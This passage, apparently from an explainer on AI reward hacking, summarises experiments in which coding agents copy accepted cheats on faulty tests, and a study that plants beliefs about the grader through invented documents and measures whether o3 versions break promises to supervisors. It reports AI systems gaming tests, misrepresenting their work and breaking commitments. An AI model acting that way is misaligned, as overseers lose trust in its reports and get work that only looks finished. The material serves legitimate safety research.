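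A model might also be playing a character. Fiction has plenty of rebellious machines and bands of outlaws, and some of the July agents wrote about sacrifice for the collective much as characters in an adventure story would. In Vaid's results, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The tendency mostly did not carry over to the fresh agent, which fits role-playing but would also fit any other influence from the earlier conversation.

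Poor judgement may explain some of the cheating. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how one can distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. Some of Vaid's agents may have trusted the faulty test. When he noted in the record that the test was wrong, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for Luna, so most Luna agents cheated even after the fault was pointed out. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded from models' written reasoning that the models knew users didn't want them to cheat and did it anyway.

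### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model is pursuing a score, its behavior should change when its beliefs about the scoring change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on this idea. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, rather than merely doing things that earn a high reward. The two usually produce the same behavior, because graders mostly reward what developers want.

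The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

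They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in its outcome-based training and given no safety training. The earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the later version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

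Persistence and poor judgement don't explain this well, because both copies faced the same task and had the same ability to judge it. A fixed shortcut doesn't explain it well either. Pretraining can't explain the growth, since both versions had the same pretraining. Another test counts against the possibility that the later version was just better at applying what it read. On choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, the grader's preference tended to have more influence as training went on. The effect changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities.

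Training a model to cheat on tests can teach it more than a particular trick. Højmark and colleagues also found that such training made a model follow the grader's supposed preferences much more. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in behavior toward those preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the model may be playing the character of an AI that wants to please its grader. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on a base model and on the same model after outcome-based training, with prompts that assign different characters. If the base model follows the grader whenever the prompt describes an ambitious AI, imitation is enough to produce reward-seeking. If only the trained model follows the grader, whatever character it plays, outcome-based training is the better explanation.

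The same method would help with Vaid's experiments. Researchers could train one copy of Luna on documents stating that visible tests decide the score, and another on documents stating that hidden, correct tests decide it. Both copies would then see a teammate's cheat being accepted. An agent that follows its peers should cheat about equally often in both cases, while one that pursues the score should mostly stop cheating when it believes hidden tests decide the score.
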